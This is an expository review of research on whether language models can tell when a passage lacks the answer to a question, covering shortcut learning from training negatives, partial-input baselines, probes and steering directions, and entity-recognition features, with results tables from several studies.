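*Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering* (Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva, 2024) tested what a model learns when its unanswerable training examples use random passages. The researchers fine-tuned Google's T5-XL language model on questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Some questions came with a passage containing the answer, and others with a random passage and the target "unanswerable".

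ChatGPT then wrote two kinds of harder test passage. For the question "Who is the actor who plays King Joffrey?", one passage praised the performance without naming the actor. The other named the actor, Jack Gleeson, but described him painting in his Dublin apartment and didn't mention the role. The table shows how often the model declined to answer.

| Negatives used in training | Random passage | Passage about the question | Passage that mentions the answer |
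|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 98.0% | 1.1% | 68.1% |
| Random passages and SQuAD 2.0 | 98.3% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

The model trained on random passages had apparently learned to decline when the passage and the question had nothing in common. A passage about King Joffrey has plenty in common with the question, so the model answered almost every time. T5-Large, a smaller version, declined only 0.8% of these questions.

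The 68.1% suggests another influence. Abdumalikov and colleagues suspect that a model is more willing to answer when it sees a name it already associates with the question. They tested this on a model trained without negatives, using passages that discussed both the question and the answer without connecting them. The model copied the right answer from 70.7% of the passages. When the researchers replaced the answer with another name of the same type, the model copied the replacement from 60.2%. Familiarity made some difference, but the model usually copied whatever plausible name was there.

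Adding the unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0 raised abstention to nearly 100%, so the model may have learned to look for an answer. The added examples and the test passages were made differently, which supports this explanation. Crowd workers wrote the SQuAD questions for existing paragraphs, while ChatGPT wrote the test passages for existing questions. But both methods produce passages that are closely related to the question without answering it, whereas the random passages were not closely related to the question.

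ChatGPT also wrote no answerable passages for comparison, so a model that declined whenever it saw ChatGPT's prose would have scored 100% on the test. Passages in the same style that named the actor would have exposed such a rule. So although the fall to 1% is good evidence that the model had learned a shortcut, the recovery is only weak evidence that it learned to recognize missing information.

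### Cuts that matter and cuts that don't

Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) made this comparison in *Do Multimodal Models Decide Consistently on Equivalent Optical Spectra?* An optical transmission spectrum records how much light of each wavelength passes through a material. Their spectra came from finely patterned silicon surfaces. Each table listed a spectrum in 29 rows, one for every 10 nanometers from 450 to 730. A typical question asks where transmission is lowest between 450 and 685 nanometers. The options are several wavelength ranges and "cannot be determined".

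The researchers fine-tuned d3-nano, a small model designed to choose among listed options, on data that included complete tables and tables with the lowest point cut out. Accuracy on new questions of this kind rose from 39% to between 88% and 100%, depending on the run. However, every question about a cut table was unanswerable, both in training and in that test. The model could therefore match the labels equally well by declining whenever any rows were missing or by declining only when the rows it needed were missing.

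A further test could separate the rules. It showed each of 54 spectra in three forms: complete, with rows cut from outside the range in the question, and with the lowest point cut from inside it. Only the cut inside the range makes the question unanswerable. If *a*<sub>in</sub> and *a*<sub>out</sub> are the shares of questions that a model declines after inside and outside cuts, the main measure is

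*D* = 100 × (*a*<sub>in</sub> − *a*<sub>out</sub>).

A related measure, Δ, is the model's accuracy after outside cuts minus its accuracy on complete tables, in percentage points. Here is how four imaginary models would score.

| Model | Declines after inside cuts | Declines after outside cuts | *D* | Accuracy on complete tables | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always declines | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
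| Never declines, but reads tables perfectly | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Declines whenever rows are missing | 100% | 100% | 0 | 100% | −100 |
| Judges correctly | 100% | 0% | +100 | 100% | 0 |

Three very different models have a *D* of 0, so telling them apart requires the other two measures. The shortcut model and the correct one would both score perfectly on a test with only inside cuts.

Wang and colleagues then tried to remove the shortcut by adding examples to the training data. One version added spectra in all three forms, so that some cut tables were answerable. The other added a similar amount of data of the original kinds. They did three training runs on each version with two passes through the data, and three more that continued until accuracy on held-back examples stopped improving.

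| Run | *D*, answerable cuts added | Δ | *D*, ordinary examples added | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two passes, run 1 | +96 | 0 | +47 | −27 |
| Two passes, run 2 | +94 | 0 | −10 | −98 |
| Two passes, run 3 | +90 | −1 | +12 | −74 |
| Longer, run 1 | +95 | +2 | −9 | −99 |
| Longer, run 2 | +90 | −2 | +53 | −35 |
| Longer, run 3 | +100 | 0 | +77 | 0 |

All six runs whose training included examples that had rows removed but were still answerable avoided the shortcut, while five of the six runs with ordinary examples kept it. In the worst case, removing rows irrelevant to the question lowered the model's accuracy by 99 percentage points. Ordinary validation did not reveal this problem. The three two-pass runs with ordinary examples scored 99–100% on held-out examples similar to their training data.

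Because the labels fit both rules, chance also affected which one a model learned. Before adding any examples, the researchers had trained three models on identical data, changing only the random seed. Cutting irrelevant text lowered accuracy by 1 and 2 points in two of them and by 54 points in the third.

The improvement partly carried over to spectra drawn as plots, although training had used only tables. *D* ranged from +56 to +86 for models trained with answerable cuts and from −6 to +50 for those trained without them. On tables from a separate set of gold nanoparticles, the two groups did about equally well. Two models that had lost 98 and 99 points after irrelevant cuts to silicon spectra lost nothing on gold. It isn't clear why, but a developer who tested only on gold would have missed the shortcut.

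These experiments used one small model and fixed question templates, and the added examples had the same form as the test. They show that training on examples that remain answerable after text is cut can remove a particular shortcut, but not that it teaches a model to notice missing information in general. The library could apply the same method by deleting irrelevant sentences from some training pages and keeping the original answers.

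Fine-tuning had also replaced one kind of error with another. GPT-6 Luna, which received no such training, almost never declined after irrelevant cuts. Its *D* on silicon tables was only +55 because it often answered after relevant cuts, even when it was allowed some reasoning.

### Training on empty passages

A developer can also make a negative example by deleting the whole passage. In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of this by training probes to predict from a language model's activations whether a passage answers a question. One probe was trained on unanswerable questions with their original passages, and another on the same questions with blanks in place of the passages. The labels and answerable examples were the same for both. The table shows how well the probes did on new SQuAD 2.0 questions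 with their real passages.

| Language model | AUROC, original passages | AUROC, emptied passages | Brier loss, original passages | Brier loss, emptied passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.947 | 0.923 | 0.088 | 0.106 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.934 | 0.904 | 0.099 | 0.121 |

Probes trained on blanks did worse because they ranked the questions less well. A badly placed threshold doesn't explain the gap, since the researchers had calibrated both kinds of probe on the same real examples.

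The gap is surprisingly small, given how little a blank resembles a real passage. But the researchers had used real passages to choose which layer of the model to read (a layer is one of its successive steps of computation). Before choosing, they tried probes trained on blanks at four layers of each model. All eight probes had an AUROC between 0.998 and 1.000 on other blanks, but between 0.534 and 0.924 on real unanswerable passages. A developer who tested only on blanks could not have known that one of the probes was barely better than chance.

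The choice of negatives also affected the answers users would see. Zhang and colleagues had each language model answer 11,873 SQuAD 2.0 questions and used the probes to block doubtful answers. For Qwen, the probe trained on blanks blocked 864 answers to unanswerable questions, but also 1,060 answers that were exactly right. The probe trained on original passages blocked 762 and 558, respectively. Blocking answers with the probe trained on blanks lowered Qwen's F1 score from 81.5 to 78.7, while using the probe trained on original passages raised it to 82.7. Gemma's score rose with both probes, from 70.7 to 76.9 with blanks and 78.9 with original passages.

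Original passages gave a lower Brier loss than blanks in 10 of 16 comparisons, each with a different combination of dataset, language model, layer and probe type. The researchers added the model's own probability of abstaining to each probe's score. Blanks did better in five of the eight comparisons that used a simpler probe, based only on the difference between the two groups' average activations, and in one of the eight that used the standard probe. Their advantage was at most 0.004, whereas the largest advantage for original passages was 0.022. Deleting a passage removes its content, its length and the presence of any text at once, so the experiment can't show which of these the probes used.

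### Predicting the label from part of the input

Four kinds of test can help the library's supplier find out which rule an assistant has learned.

| Test | What the supplier does | Sign of a possible shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Partial-input baseline | Trains a classifier on the questions without the pages | It predicts the labels well |
| Answerable control | Deletes the board-games sentence and asks about the late fee | The assistant declines |
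| Minimal pair | Asks the same question with and without the fee sentence | The assistant treats both pages alike |
| Unseen kind of negative | Asks about the fee using a page that never mentioned it | The assistant answers |

Researchers can use a partial-input baseline to check a dataset before testing a model on it. Whether a page answers a question depends on both the page and the question, so a classifier given only the question should do little better than guessing. If it does much better, the questions themselves contain clues to the label.

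RepLiQA, the dataset built from invented documents, has strong clues of this kind. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in its questions, and it reached an AUROC of 0.982 without access to the documents. Another classifier used only the word counts of the question and the document. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions, was 95.3%. The probes on Qwen and Gemma, which had access to the full text, reached 91.6% and 86.8%.

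The word-count classifier's balanced accuracy also rose, from 75.3% after training on blanks to 95.3% after training on original documents. Because this classifier can't understand text, a similar improvement in a probe on RepLiQA isn't evidence of understanding. SQuAD 2.0 was a fairer test because the question-only and word-count classifiers were both near chance, with AUROCs of 0.558 and 0.533.

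Simple classifiers can miss clues that a language model would find. When Asai and Choi gave BERT only the questions from SQuAD 2.0, it predicted answerability with 63.0% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Zhang and colleagues' word-based classifier had a balanced accuracy of 54.3%. The two studies used different training and test questions, but the gap is a reason to use a baseline about as capable as the model under study.

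Natural questions contain stronger clues. On TyDi QA, a set of questions that native speakers of 11 languages wrote without seeing the answer, a model given only the question reached 70.2% accuracy. Always choosing the more common label gave 58.2%, and a full question-answering model reached 79.4%. The question alone therefore accounted for more than half of the full model's gain over always choosing the more common label. On SQuAD 2.0, where a full model reached 94.1%, it accounted for less than a third.

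Some of these clues are legitimate, as when a question is too vague for any article to answer, but others reflect the labeling rules. Asai and Choi checked 50 Google searches that both the question-only classifier and a full model had classified correctly, and found that 14% needed a list or a comparison, such as "top 10 air defense systems in the world". Annotators often marked these unanswerable because no single paragraph covered them. A model that learns to decline such searches would be wrong to decline one when the library has a page with the list.

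### What a baseline can't settle

A dataset can pass this test and still contain a shortcut. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrated this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, using pairs of sentences. The task was to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They added a code word to each sentence, chosen so that only the two words together revealed the label. A classifier that sees one sentence has to guess, but one that sees both can use the code words to label every pair correctly without understanding either sentence.

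Feng and colleagues found a milder case in real data. A classifier that saw only the second sentence was right 70.1% of the time. Adding just the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, though a person couldn't tell from a noun such as "camera" whether a boy is crying.

Random passages can create the same problem. If each question appears once with its own passage and once with another question's, and each passage is also used both ways, neither the question nor the passage alone predicts the label, so both partial-input baselines fail. But counting the words the question and passage share would separate most matched pairs from mismatched ones, and T5-XL seems to have learned something close to that.

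A strong baseline doesn't prove that a full model uses the shortcut, either. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took examples whose labels simple classifiers could predict, mostly from one part of the input. They rewrote the rest of each example by hand so that the right label changed, producing 600 new examples. A model that ignored the rewritten part would keep its old prediction and be wrong. RoBERTa, trained on the original flawed data, got about three-quarters of the new examples right, though only 42% for one type of change.

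RoBERTa had therefore learned to use the context despite the clues in the training data. A model trained on RepLiQA might likewise check the document, but a high score on RepLiQA can't show whether it does.

### Matched deletions and minimal pairs

Controls that remain answerable after a similar edit test the model directly. *SELD* (2026), which studies shortening long documents before a model reads them, compares two deletions of equal length from the same text. One removes a sentence that the answer depends on, and the other removes a different sentence. The paper's detector scores how much evidence each deletion removed. Among pairs where the model's answer stayed the same after both deletions, the detector scored the harmful one higher in 82.7% of cases, where chance is 50%. Neither the text's length nor the fact that a sentence was deleted can explain this result, since both were the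 same within each pair. The drop in the answer's probability, a more obvious signal, identified the harmful deletion only 53.9% of the time.

Controls can also show what causes a model's mistakes. *TPBench* (2026) uses conversations in which a user changes an earlier request, as a library patron might change the branch for a book pickup. On one of its two datasets, the model gave the outdated value 6.2% of the time when it had the full conversation. Deleting the message with the change raised this to 28.6%, and also deleting the other messages that contained the answer raised it to 48.4%. Matched deletions of other messages left the rate at 6.2% and 4.4%, so the additional errors came from the lost information, not the shorter conversation. The model explicitly declined to answer at most 1.3% of the time in any condition.

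A control rules out only the artifacts that it reproduces. Zhang and colleagues built a small test in which they inserted either a piece of evidence or an irrelevant sentence into a short scenario, keeping the number of tokens equal so that length could not reveal the label. A classifier using only which words appeared in the scenario still had a balanced accuracy above 98.9%.

The control must also be edited in the same way as the negative. In *You Only Pass Once*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) built a test from puzzles that give two observations and ask which of two explanations is more plausible. They removed one observation in the answerable controls but replaced both with unrelated text in the negatives, so a model could pass merely by spotting unrelated text. A simple score from an early layer separated complete puzzles from the negatives with an AUROC of 0.905. The researchers concluded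 that their edits leave a surface trace, because they doubt that a model could judge so early whether it has enough information. That is plausible, but nobody has established at which layer such a judgment forms.

Minimal pairs remove clues other than the missing information, such as the question's subject, wording and difficulty. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) makes such pairs from linguistic puzzles by deleting one example that the solution requires. It notes that the unanswerable questions in earlier tests usually had no answerable partner. But each unanswerable puzzle is one example shorter than its partner, and a model could use that difference as a clue. Ruling this out requires a third version of the puzzle that omits an example the solution doesn't require.

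Swapping information instead of deleting it keeps the length nearly constant. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) takes multiple-choice questions about Arctic science and replaces the right option with another wrong one. The question and the number of options stay the same. But the question still has an answer in the source paper, so the test measures whether a model detects that none of the listed options is right. A model could do that well and still fail to detect that information is missing from a document.

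### Negatives made in a different way

The remaining test uses negatives made by a procedure not used in training. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B to judge whether a passage contains enough information to answer a question. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The table shows the share of correct judgments for two of their four datasets.

| Training | SQuAD 2.0 | RepLiQA |
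|---|---|---|
| None, the model is simply asked | 85.6% | 87.0% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 89.2% | 75.6% |
| RepLiQA | 69.4% | 99.7% |

Each model improved on the dataset it was trained on but did worse on the other than it had before training. Across all four datasets, scores averaged 91.2% on familiar data and 68.9% on unfamiliar data, compared with 71.3% for simply asking the model. A fixed direction in the model's activations lost only 2.3 points when applied to a different dataset. The model trained on RepLiQA scored highest on its own dataset and dropped the most on others. RepLiQA's labels can almost be predicted from the questions alone, so this model had probably learned how those questions are worded.

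A drop like this could occur even if the model didn't rely on an artifact, because the datasets also differ in subject, passage length and the kind of information that is missing. The model might have learned a valid way to detect only one kind of missing information, as Tran and colleagues' models may have done.

If a model also recognizes unanswerable questions made by a different procedure from the one used in training, that is stronger evidence that it has learned to detect missing information, because a trace left only by the training procedure couldn't explain the result. This holds only if the model still answers the answerable questions in the new data and the two procedures don't leave the same trace.

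Luo and colleagues trained a small network that adjusts a 7B model's activations and lets it decline to answer. After training on MuSiQue, the model wrongly declined 26.9% of the answerable examples in an unfamiliar test. That figure fell to 9.9% when the researchers replaced half of the training examples with examples from their observation puzzles. The greater variety may have helped, but the new training data may also simply have matched the test better, because the researchers used the same editing procedure to make the unanswerable examples in both. With the mixed training data, the model chose correctly between answering and declining 74.4% of the time. The same model without this training managed 78.4% when given a "cannot answer" option and a suitable threshold.

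## Do a model's internal activations show that it lacks an answer?

Luo and colleagues found that a fixed direction in the model's activations kept nearly all of its accuracy on new datasets, while fine-tuned models lost much of theirs. One explanation is that language models' activations already indicate when information is missing, and that fine-tuning on a single dataset mostly teaches them that dataset's peculiarities.

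Evidence from inside a model can support three different claims:

- Researchers can read from the activations whether the library's page gives the late fee.
- The model uses that information when it answers or declines.
- Acting on the information, or training the model with it, improves the assistant's replies.

Showing that a model's activations contain some information and showing that the model uses it require separate evidence. For example, the activations probably also reveal how long the page is, but the model may ignore length when it decides whether to answer.

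### Probes and differences of means

Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, trained probes on three models with 11 to 30 billion weights:

1. Give the model 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions, each with a passage.
2. Record the last layer's activations, **h**, for the first token of each reply.
3. Fit a list of weights **w** and a constant *b* so that 1/(1 + e<sup>−(**w** · **h** + *b*)</sup>) is close to 1 for unanswerable questions and close to 0 for answerable ones.
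4. Use the same formula on new questions.

The language model itself doesn't change. The table shows F1 scores for recognizing unanswerable questions with Flan-UL2, which has 20 billion weights. The last column shows the score for declining every question, calculated from the share of questions that are unanswerable.

| Dataset | Model's replies | Model's replies, with a hint | Probe, no hint | Declining everything |
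|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 46.3 | 92.3 | 90.4 | 66.7 |
| Natural Questions | 13.8 | 83.9 | 87.3 | 81.6 |
| MuSiQue | 6.8 | 67.3 | 78.3 | 57.4 |

When Flan-UL2 wasn't given a hint about what to reply if the passage lacked the answer, it answered most of the unanswerable questions, yet the probe identified many of them as unanswerable. Adding the hint greatly improved the model's replies but changed the probe's scores by less than a point, so it probably affected what the model did with information it already had. The hint also lowered F1 on answerable questions by an average of 8.3% across the three models.

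Slobodkin and colleagues then tested each probe on the other datasets. The scores fell but stayed well above those of probes that read the first layer, and the researchers took this as a sign that the model represents unanswerability abstractly. But the first layer is too weak a baseline, because it has not yet combined the reply's first token with the question or passage. Probes on it scored between 15 and 48, which is worse than declining every question would score.

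Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, replaced the fitted weights with a difference of means. They averaged the activations over *M* unanswerable examples and over *N* answerable ones, then subtracted:

**v** = (1/*M*) Σ **h**<sub>unanswerable</sub> − (1/*N*) Σ **h**<sub>answerable</sub>

The score for a new question is **h** · **v** / ‖**v**‖, which measures how far the model's activations lie in the direction of **v**. If the score exceeds a threshold, the detector labels the question unanswerable.

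A fitted probe can point in a very different direction from the difference of means. Suppose a model had only two activations, which vary independently. On average, the first is higher by 2 on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, and the second is higher by 1. Within each group of questions, the first has a variance of 4 and the second 0.25. The difference of means is (2, 1), which depends mostly on the first activation. Dividing each difference by that activation's variance gives the direction that best separates the groups, (0.5, 4), which depends mostly on the second.

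*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) gives the general version of this calculation, which suggests why fitted probes may be fragile. If the second activation reflects a quirk of the training passages, the probe will rely on that quirk far more than the difference of means does.

### Directions on unfamiliar datasets

Lavi and colleagues tested both methods on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using SQuAD 2.0, RepLiQA, Natural Questions and MuSiQue. On the dataset used to build each method, the trained classifier caught about 87% of unanswerable questions and the difference of means caught about 83%. On unseen datasets, recall fell by an average of 30.2% for the classifier and 7.4% for the difference of means.

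Recall counts only unanswerable questions, so it doesn't measure false alarms. Here are some of the results for Llama, before and after the researchers reset the threshold with labeled examples from the new dataset. Each cell gives the share of unanswerable questions caught, then the share of answerable questions accepted.

| Direction from | Tested on | Original threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
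| SQuAD 2.0 | RepLiQA | 90.5% / 92.9% | 92.0% / 90.9% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | MuSiQue | 97.9% / 16.4% | 76.7% / 77.2% |
| MuSiQue | SQuAD 2.0 | 18.5% / 99.6% | 78.1% / 87.0% |
| Natural Questions | MuSiQue | 96.0% / 28.2% | 95.8% / 29.3% |

The SQuAD direction kept its high recall on MuSiQue by rejecting more than four-fifths of the answerable questions. A new threshold fixed this, so the direction had ranked the questions fairly well. Resetting the threshold barely helped in the last row, however. Overall, directions from other datasets came within 2.6% of those derived from the test dataset itself with new thresholds. The researchers reset the threshold only for the direction, and the classifier might also have recovered with a new one.

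The success on RepLiQA is the most informative result in the table. RepLiQA's labels can almost be predicted from the wording of its questions, but a direction computed from SQuAD 2.0 couldn't be based on those clues.

The directions carried over less well to false premises. With new thresholds, their F1 scores were 71–79 on SelfAware, the set of questions without an agreed answer, but only 59–62 on CREPE, a set of questions with false premises. The researchers also checked 100 of the detector's errors on passages and found that 26 of the questions had the wrong label.

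### Different reasons for having no answer

A model should decline to answer when a page doesn't contain the answer, when the question leaves out a needed detail, and when nobody knows the answer, but its internal activations might differ across these cases.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* tests this on six models from four families, with 8 to 31 billion weights each. It uses two datasets for each of three reasons a question may be unanswerable. SUM and UMWP contain math problems with missing information, SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue pair questions with passages that lack the answer, and SelfAware and KUQ contain questions whose answers nobody knows. The researchers trained a probe on one dataset and applied it to the others without retraining it.

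Probes trained on one dataset worked well on another when the questions in both lacked an answer for the same reason. AUROC was 0.77–0.97 between the two mathematics sets and 0.77–0.90 between the two passage sets, in both directions and for every model. Word choice can't explain much of this transfer. A classifier that used only word counts, with rare words weighted more heavily, scored 0.24 on SUM and 0.48 on MuSiQue, no better than chance. Both datasets consist of closely matched pairs, so vocabulary is of little use for predicting the label.

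Results were much less stable between mathematics and passages. At the layer that worked best across the first four datasets tested, probes trained on mathematics and tested on SQuAD 2.0, or the reverse, had AUROCs of 0.66–0.94. When the researchers added MuSiQue and KUQ, the best common layer changed in three models, and the range widened to 0.38–0.94. A developer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether mathematics and passages share a signal by probing different layers of the same model.

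Probes trained on SelfAware seemed to have learned something different. They were almost perfect on SelfAware, with an AUROC of about 0.995, but near chance on SUM, at 0.46–0.57. Word counts alone separated answerable from unanswerable questions equally well in SelfAware and KUQ, at 0.94, and a word-count classifier trained on either set scored 0.89–0.91 on the other. Both sets take their answerable questions from trivia collections, so a probe may only have learned to recognize trivia.

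To check, the researchers predicted each question's activations from its word counts, subtracted the prediction, and trained new probes on what remained. The table shows how well these probes did on SUM after being trained on SelfAware.

| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after removing word clues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.51 | 0.80 |
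| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.53 |

The new probes still worked on SelfAware, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92, so the signal had not come only from word clues. In three of the six models, their AUROC on mathematics now also exceeded 0.65, the limit the researchers had set in advance for poor transfer. Much of the apparent separation in those models had come from vocabulary.

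Comparing the angles between directions was also inconclusive. In the raw activations of all six models, the direction for questions nobody can answer was farther from the mathematics and passage directions than those two were from each other. After the researchers rescaled the activations so that highly variable ones no longer dominated, this difference disappeared in every model and significantly reversed in three. They therefore leave open whether models represent such questions separately, which seems right. Settling this would require a dataset in which unknowable and answerable questions share vocabulary and style.

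### A dictionary of features

A probe learns its direction from labeled examples, so it can pick up their artifacts. A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations **x** from a large dictionary of directions **d**<sub>*j*</sub>:

**x** ≈ Σ *a*<sub>*j*</sub> **d**<sub>*j*</sub> + **b**

Training forces nearly all the amounts *a*<sub>*j*</sub> to be zero for any given input, so each direction tends to stand for something fairly specific. Researchers call these directions features. If a model represents answerability in general, one feature might correspond to it.

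In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) searched for such a feature among about 131,000 in Gemma 2. They used 2,000 SQuAD 2.0 examples to find promising features, then tested those features on other kinds of question, including yes-or-no questions, equations with an undefined variable, and questions about an invented celebrity's age.

On SQuAD 2.0 itself, the best features were about 80% accurate and ordinary probes about 90%. Both did well on equations at one of the two layers tested. The features did badly on yes-or-no questions. The probe did badly on celebrities, where a few features did considerably better. Combining several features improved accuracy on familiar data, but on unfamiliar data the combinations did no better than the best single feature. The probes' accuracy on new datasets depended strongly on which training examples were sampled.

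For every dataset, some feature exceeded 80% accuracy, but a search on SQuAD 2.0 often failed to find it. Heindrich and colleagues conclude that good features exist and that the usual search misses them. With so many candidates, a search on one dataset can also select a feature that responds to that dataset's quirks. This can happen even when the dictionary is built without labels, if researchers then use labels to choose features from it.

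### When the question arrives in pieces

People often reveal what they want over several messages. A patron might mention a late museum pass, then say how late it is, and then say which branch lent it. *Knowing When Not to Answer* includes 423 such conversations, in which each user message adds one condition of a task. The researchers labeled each of the 1,661 points in these conversations by whether the user had supplied everything the task required by then.

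Probes trained on single questions failed on conversations. At the middle and late layers, where they had worked best, their AUROC was 0.20–0.55 in three of the four models tested, so they sometimes did worse than chance (0.5). In 74–98% of conversations, they classified the information as complete one or two messages too early.

New probes trained on the conversations reached 0.925–0.935, but a count of how far the conversation had progressed scored 0.934. In comparisons between conversations at the same message number, the probes averaged 0.79–0.81 and a word-count classifier scored 0.79. The activations do contain the information, but there is no sign that the probes detected anything beyond the words of the users' messages.

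### What happens when researchers change the signal

Researchers can test whether a model uses a signal by removing or strengthening it and checking whether the replies change. Slobodkin and colleagues edited Flan-UL2's last-layer activations so that no linear probe could separate answerable from unanswerable SQuAD questions. The model's own F1 for recognizing unanswerable questions fell from 50.1 to 31.2, while its F1 on answerable questions fell only from 94.1 to 91.8.

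The model therefore seems to depend on something the edit removed. But the last layer comes just before the model outputs its next token, so the edit may have removed the tendency to begin a reply with "unanswerable" rather than removing an earlier judgment about the passage.

Lavi and colleagues steered their models by adding their direction to the activations near the middle of each model. At the greatest strength they tried, the models abstained in 96% of cases, including on 95.2% of the answerable questions. Subtracting the direction reduced abstention to 19.4% on unanswerable questions and 2.0% on answerable ones. The direction clearly affects whether the model declines, but this was partly guaranteed, because the researchers had computed many candidate directions and kept the one that most increased the probability of "un", the first token of "unanswerable".

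Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, distinguished between opening a reply like a refusal and actually refusing. In Qwen3 1.7B, pushing the activations far enough in one direction made every reply start like a refusal, usually with a word such as "As". Only about a third went on to refuse, and the rest went back to answering. About a third also refused when Kazei supplied the opening word and left the activations alone. Pushing the activations the opposite way turned most refusals into invented answers but left correct answers intact, so the direction appears to control how the reply begins rather than what the model knows.

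Kazei also found that Qwen refused 147 of the 784 factual questions, all of them about events after its training data ended. On obscure questions about earlier events, the model never refused and answered about two-thirds incorrectly. Nearly all of the questions about later events name a year, and the model had apparently learned to decline questions with recent dates. A probe still predicted refusals 7.4 percentage points better than the question's wording, topic and expected difficulty did, but that doesn't show that the probe can detect what the model doesn't know.

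A direction that detects a concept well may be a poor choice for steering. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions ranging from one adjusted for variance to the plain difference of means, while holding side effects on unrelated text constant. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for detection in all three models. For "unknown", the concept most relevant here, the best directions for detection and steering were less clearly separate.

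### Familiar names

Models may decline to answer about an invented person because they don't recognize the name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that respond to this. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, or unknown if it got them all wrong. For each feature, they computed

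*s* = (share of unknown names that activate it) − (share of known names that activate it).

They then chose the feature whose lowest score across the four types of name was highest, to find one that worked for all four. This feature activates on "Michael Joordan" and on an invented Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine". Another feature, chosen the same way, activates on known names such as LeBron James.

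Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Preventing the model from using the feature greatly reduced its refusals. The features came from the base model, before it was fine-tuned as an assistant, so fine-tuning probably connected refusal to an existing signal.

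Ferrando and colleagues also traced part of the mechanism. Some components of the model attend to the name and copy facts associated with it to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made these components attend less to the name, even for people the model had learned about.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's online series on how models work internally. They traced how features influenced each other as the model replied to a question about which sport Michael Batkin plays. A group of "can't answer" features was active, apparently by default in any conversation with a user. When the question named Michael Jordan, features for a known person and a known answer suppressed that group, and the model replied "basketball". This default is counterintuitive,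 as Anthropic notes, since a model's initial training rewards it for completing any sentence.

Interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. But strengthening the features for unfamiliar names didn't make it refuse to answer about Jordan, and useful effects required changes much larger than the features' normal activity. The researchers conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

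The same mechanism can explain some wrong answers. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper he didn't write. His name activated the known-name features, which partly switched off the "can't answer" features even though the model lacked the requested fact. When the researchers weakened the known-name and known-answer features enough, the model declined to answer. It had declined without intervention when asked about a less famous researcher.

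This supports An and colleagues' suggestion that familiar names create an illusion of knowledge. A library assistant with such a mechanism might decline to discuss an unknown local author but invent a minor work by George Eliot. The assistant also can't use name recognition to tell whether the library's page lists the late fee.

Ferrando and colleagues looked separately for a feature that predicts wrong answers when the model doesn't refuse. The best such feature in a small Gemma chat model had an AUROC of 0.732. It also activates on ordinary news text about undisclosed or undetermined facts, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

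### Does acting on the signal improve answers?

*Knowing When Not to Answer* tested using a probe to decide when a model should decline to answer. The system declined if the probe gave a question more than a 50% chance of being unanswerable, and otherwise the model answered. The unanswerable questions in each test were unanswerable for different reasons than those the probe had trained on. The table shows how often the system either answered correctly or declined an unanswerable question.

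| Model | Ordinary replies | Probe as trigger | One-line prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 37.8% | 58.9% | 63.6% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 37.8% | 52.5% | 61.1% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 42.7% | 60.9% | 66.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 31.5% | 51.5% | 58.2% |

The probe helped every model, but one line in the prompt telling the model to abstain when appropriate helped more. For Qwen and Granite, the researchers traced the probe's shortfall to its threshold. The probe flagged 94–99% of the mathematics problems and none of the SQuAD questions, though it usually ranked questions within a dataset better than chance. With Qwen, it blocked 64% of all answerable questions. No other single threshold they tried closed the gap, because a value that suits mathematics problems doesn't suit questions about passages.

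In conversations, the probe triggered a clarifying question instead of an abstention. Of the questions it triggered, 74–88% came when information was missing, compared with 54–58% of randomly timed questions. But the probe significantly improved the final results for only two of the four models and made Qwen's worse.

Better detection would have added little. A trigger that was always right about whether information was missing raised success by at most 8 percentage points over the probe, and Qwen still did worse with it than with its ordinary replies (72.1% compared with 76.4%). An early answer also does little harm if the conversation continues. In one bake sale example, the model answered $144, then corrected this to $108 when the user mentioned that a quarter of the muffins were for charity. Restating all the user's messages before the final answer worked better than the probe for all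 four models, though only barely for Ministral.

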